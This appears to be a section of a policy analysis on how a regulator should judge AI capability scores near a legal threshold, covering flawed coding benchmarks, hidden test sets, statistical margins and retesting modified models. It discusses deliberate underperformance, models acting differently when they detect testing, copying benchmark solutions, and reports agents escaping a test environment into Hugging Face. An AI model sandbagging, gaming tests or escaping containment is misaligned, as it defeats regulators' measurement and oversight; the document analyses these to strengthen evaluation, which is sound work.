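Suppose the regulator repeats the provider's test with a better harness, and the model completes 625 of 880 tasks, or 71%. Before comparing this score with the cut-off, the regulator needs to know whether the tasks are sound. In 2026, OpenAI found serious faults in two of the best-known software benchmarks.

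SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real faults from open-source programs. The model is given a description of the fault and the program's code, and hidden tests then check whether its repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In one, the hidden test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair would fail unless the model guessed the name.

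If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the leading models were near that limit. Hobbhahn and colleagues had proposed a 50-task version of this benchmark for the EU's test four months earlier. A random sample of 50 tasks would contain about eight of the flawed problems.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also each reproduce from memory the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month improvement in the best score. Leaks and faulty tests reinforce each other, because remembering the original repair helps most on tasks where a fair attempt would fail.

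OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the full set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

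Some tests in SWE-bench Pro are so strict that they reject good repairs, while others check too little and accept incomplete ones. The best model scored 80.3%, but OpenAI estimates that only about 70% of the tasks are sound. Even if that model solved every sound task, it must have passed about a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

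Neither of OpenAI's audits would have caught every flaw. The first covered only problems that a model had trouble with, so it was more likely to find tests that were too strict than ones that were too lenient. The second closely examined only what the filter had flagged. A regulator should check a random sample of all its tasks, including those that every model passes.

The regulator should also decide which tasks are faulty without knowing how the model did on them. Suppose 44 of the 880 tasks are faulty. Removing them would raise the model's score from 71% to 75% if it had failed them all, but lower it to 69.5%, just below the cut-off, if it had passed them all. A provider that could challenge tasks one by one after the test would choose those its model had passed.

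### Public and hidden tasks

Keeping test tasks secret is the usual way to deal with leaks. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In October, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with NIST's AI centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models typically answered about half of the questions correctly and the best about 67%. Scale presents DualChem as a way to study how much models help novices, but these figures measure only the models' own accuracy.

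When testers send secret test questions to a model on its developer's servers, the developer could record them and train the next model on them. The Commission's power to switch off logging helps guard against this.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Engineers could expose the faults in SWE-bench because anyone can read its tasks, but a provider that fails a hidden test can't tell whether the questions were fair. The Commission's rules partly solve this in cases that could end in a fine. Outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file if they agree to keep it confidential, so they could check the hidden tasks without passing them on to the developers.

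A good arrangement would combine a public set of tasks, which providers can use to test themselves, with a hidden set of similar tasks for the regulator. If a model scores 85% on the public set and 71% on the hidden one, it may have learned the public answers, or the hidden tasks may be harder. To find out which, the regulator can give both sets to a model whose training ended before the public set appeared. If that model shows the same gap, the hidden tasks are harder.

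### When a developer or a model holds back

A provider that wants its model to stay below the cut-off has an incentive to make it score badly. It could train the model to fail the public tasks or run it in a poor set-up. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. They consider a poor set-up easier to disguise in agent tests than in question-and-answer tests, where the instructions can specify almost everything.

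They also propose that the regulator's result should take precedence if the regulator gets substantially better performance with the methods the provider claims to have used. Under this rule, a regulator's score of 71% would replace the provider's 64% if both came from the same set-up. In the example, the regulator used a better harness, so it isn't clear that the rule would apply. Astra's scores suggest that it should apply there too, as long as customers could realistically use the harness.

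The regulator should average all the runs with each set-up and use the highest average, not the highest single run. If repeated runs typically land 1.5 points from the model's true average, the best of five will on average be 1.7 points too high, and the best of ten 2.3 points too high.

Models are a harder problem than developers, because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, even if nobody at the company intended that. Repeating the test doesn't help if the model recognises the second one too. The regulator can make its tasks look more like ordinary work and mix them with real requests. If it has access to the weights, it could also briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks, which might bring out an ability that prompting doesn't.

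A model's success rate normally falls as tasks get harder, so results that show a model failing easy tasks and passing hard ones are worth re-examining. The cause may be innocent, such as the token limit that spoiled DeepSeek-R1's run. None of these checks can prove that a model performed as well as it could.

Agents can also do real damage during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. PYMNTS links the incident to calls for better testing. A regulator that removes a model's filters and gives it tools needs to contain it at least as securely as the developer does.

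### One point above the cut-off

The regulator has checked its tasks and found no faults that change the result, so the score is still 71%. With 880 tasks, the 95% margin of error is three percentage points, so the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from 68% to 74%. A model with a true rate exactly at the 70% cut-off would score 71% or more about a quarter of the time. If the regulator had no other evidence, it could put the chance that the model's true rate is above the cut-off at about 74%.

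Adding tasks would narrow the margin, but reducing it from three points to one would take nine times as many, or nearly 8,000. Running the same tasks again is cheaper than adding new ones but, like GDPval's repeated grading, less useful. Five runs would leave the margin somewhere between 1.3 and three points, depending on how often the model gets the same result on each task. NIST's report AI 800-3, which uses results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, describes statistical models that often estimate this uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

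The decision then depends on which mistake is worse. If the regulator wrongly classifies the model, the provider pays for tests, reports and security that the law didn't require, and may delay its release. If the regulator wrongly clears it, a capable model goes on sale without those protections. The regulator should classify the model if the chance that it is above the cut-off, multiplied by the harm from wrongly clearing it, is greater than the chance that it is below, multiplied by the harm from wrongly classifying it.

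| Which mistake costs more | Required chance that the model is above 70% | Lowest score at which to classify |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly clearing it, by ten times | 9% | 68% |
| Neither | 50% | 70% |
| Wrongly classifying it, by ten times | 91% | 72% |

At 71%, the regulator should classify the model unless wrongly classifying it would do nearly three times as much harm as wrongly clearing it. As with precautionary safeguards, the harm is more likely to be that large if classification leads to a ban than if it leads to reporting and monitoring duties. The Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, only if it has found what looks like a breach of the Act, and a borderline score alone would not be enough.

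The example treats the cut-off as a real boundary, though a model with a true score of 70.1% is hardly more dangerous than one with 69.9%. If harm rises gradually with capability, an error of one or two points does little damage either way. The larger danger is an error that the margin doesn't include, such as using the wrong harness, which made a 37-point difference in Astra's case.

The regulator could test the model again on fresh tasks before deciding, but it would then have to combine all the results. If the provider could choose which result to keep, retesting would give it more chances to get a low score. A model with a true success rate of 71% has about a 26% chance of scoring below 70% on one test, but a 59% chance of doing so at least once in three.

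The regulator should publish these rules in advance, and official guidance doesn't yet supply them. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide for evaluators, doesn't cover how to interpret results. In EU proceedings that could lead to a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and could easily challenge a rule invented after the test.

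The regulator should also report how consistent the model is because, as the Princeton comment on NIST's draft argues, accuracy alone is not enough. If a model always completes the same 71% of tasks, an employer who knows which ones they are can use it for those, but if it has a 71% chance on every task, the employer has to check its work every time.

### When to measure a modified model again

Developers keep changing their models after release, so the regulator also has to decide how long its result stays valid. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) addresses when a modified model should count as a new one under the AI Act. The same four researchers proposed the ability test for general-purpose models, and their main suggestion is to run that test on the original and modified versions and add up the changes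 in the four ability levels.

Suppose one modified version gains 0.2 levels in each of the four abilities and another gains 0.8 in reasoning alone. Both have a total change of 0.8, but the largest single change is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the total because it takes every ability into account and because successive changes in the same direction add up. The largest change is more informative for a regulator worried about one dangerous skill. Whichever measure it uses, the regulator should compare each version with the last one it tested, not the one just before, because a developer could otherwise make a large change in ten small steps.

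Four general abilities can miss a narrow change. Extra training on virology might barely affect a model's reasoning or comprehension, yet greatly increase what it knows about viruses. For such cases, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a second measure, which compares the two versions' answers to the same multiple-choice questions and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

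The result is 1 if the versions always agree with complete confidence and 0 if they agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Suppose both versions get 80% right on questions with four options. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they agree on 90%, the result is 0.71. The versions have identical scores but give different answers to one question in ten, and the regulator could check whether those questions share a subject.

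Both methods require new tests, an expense the regulator hoped to avoid. It would be cheaper to judge a modification by the money, computing power or training data it used. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that nobody has shown how well these quantities predict a change in behaviour, and that adding a skill is much harder than removing one. They propose experiments for each common type of modification. For example, researchers could store several models' weights at lower and lower precision, test every version, and see whether the loss of precision predicts the change in ability. The study sets no threshold for any of its measures, because Pacchiardi and colleagues regard that as a policy choice.

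Some models could also keep learning from their users after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers will soon be able to guarantee in advance how much such a model might change. The regulator would have to test it at regular intervals, because no new version would prompt a test.

In this scheme, better prompts, new tools and a new harness don't count as changes to the model, because the weights stay the same. That makes sense for deciding who has to write new documentation, but it is a poor rule for deciding when to measure again, since Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights. A regulator should reopen a result when a provider releases a substantially better harness, as well as when it retrains the model.
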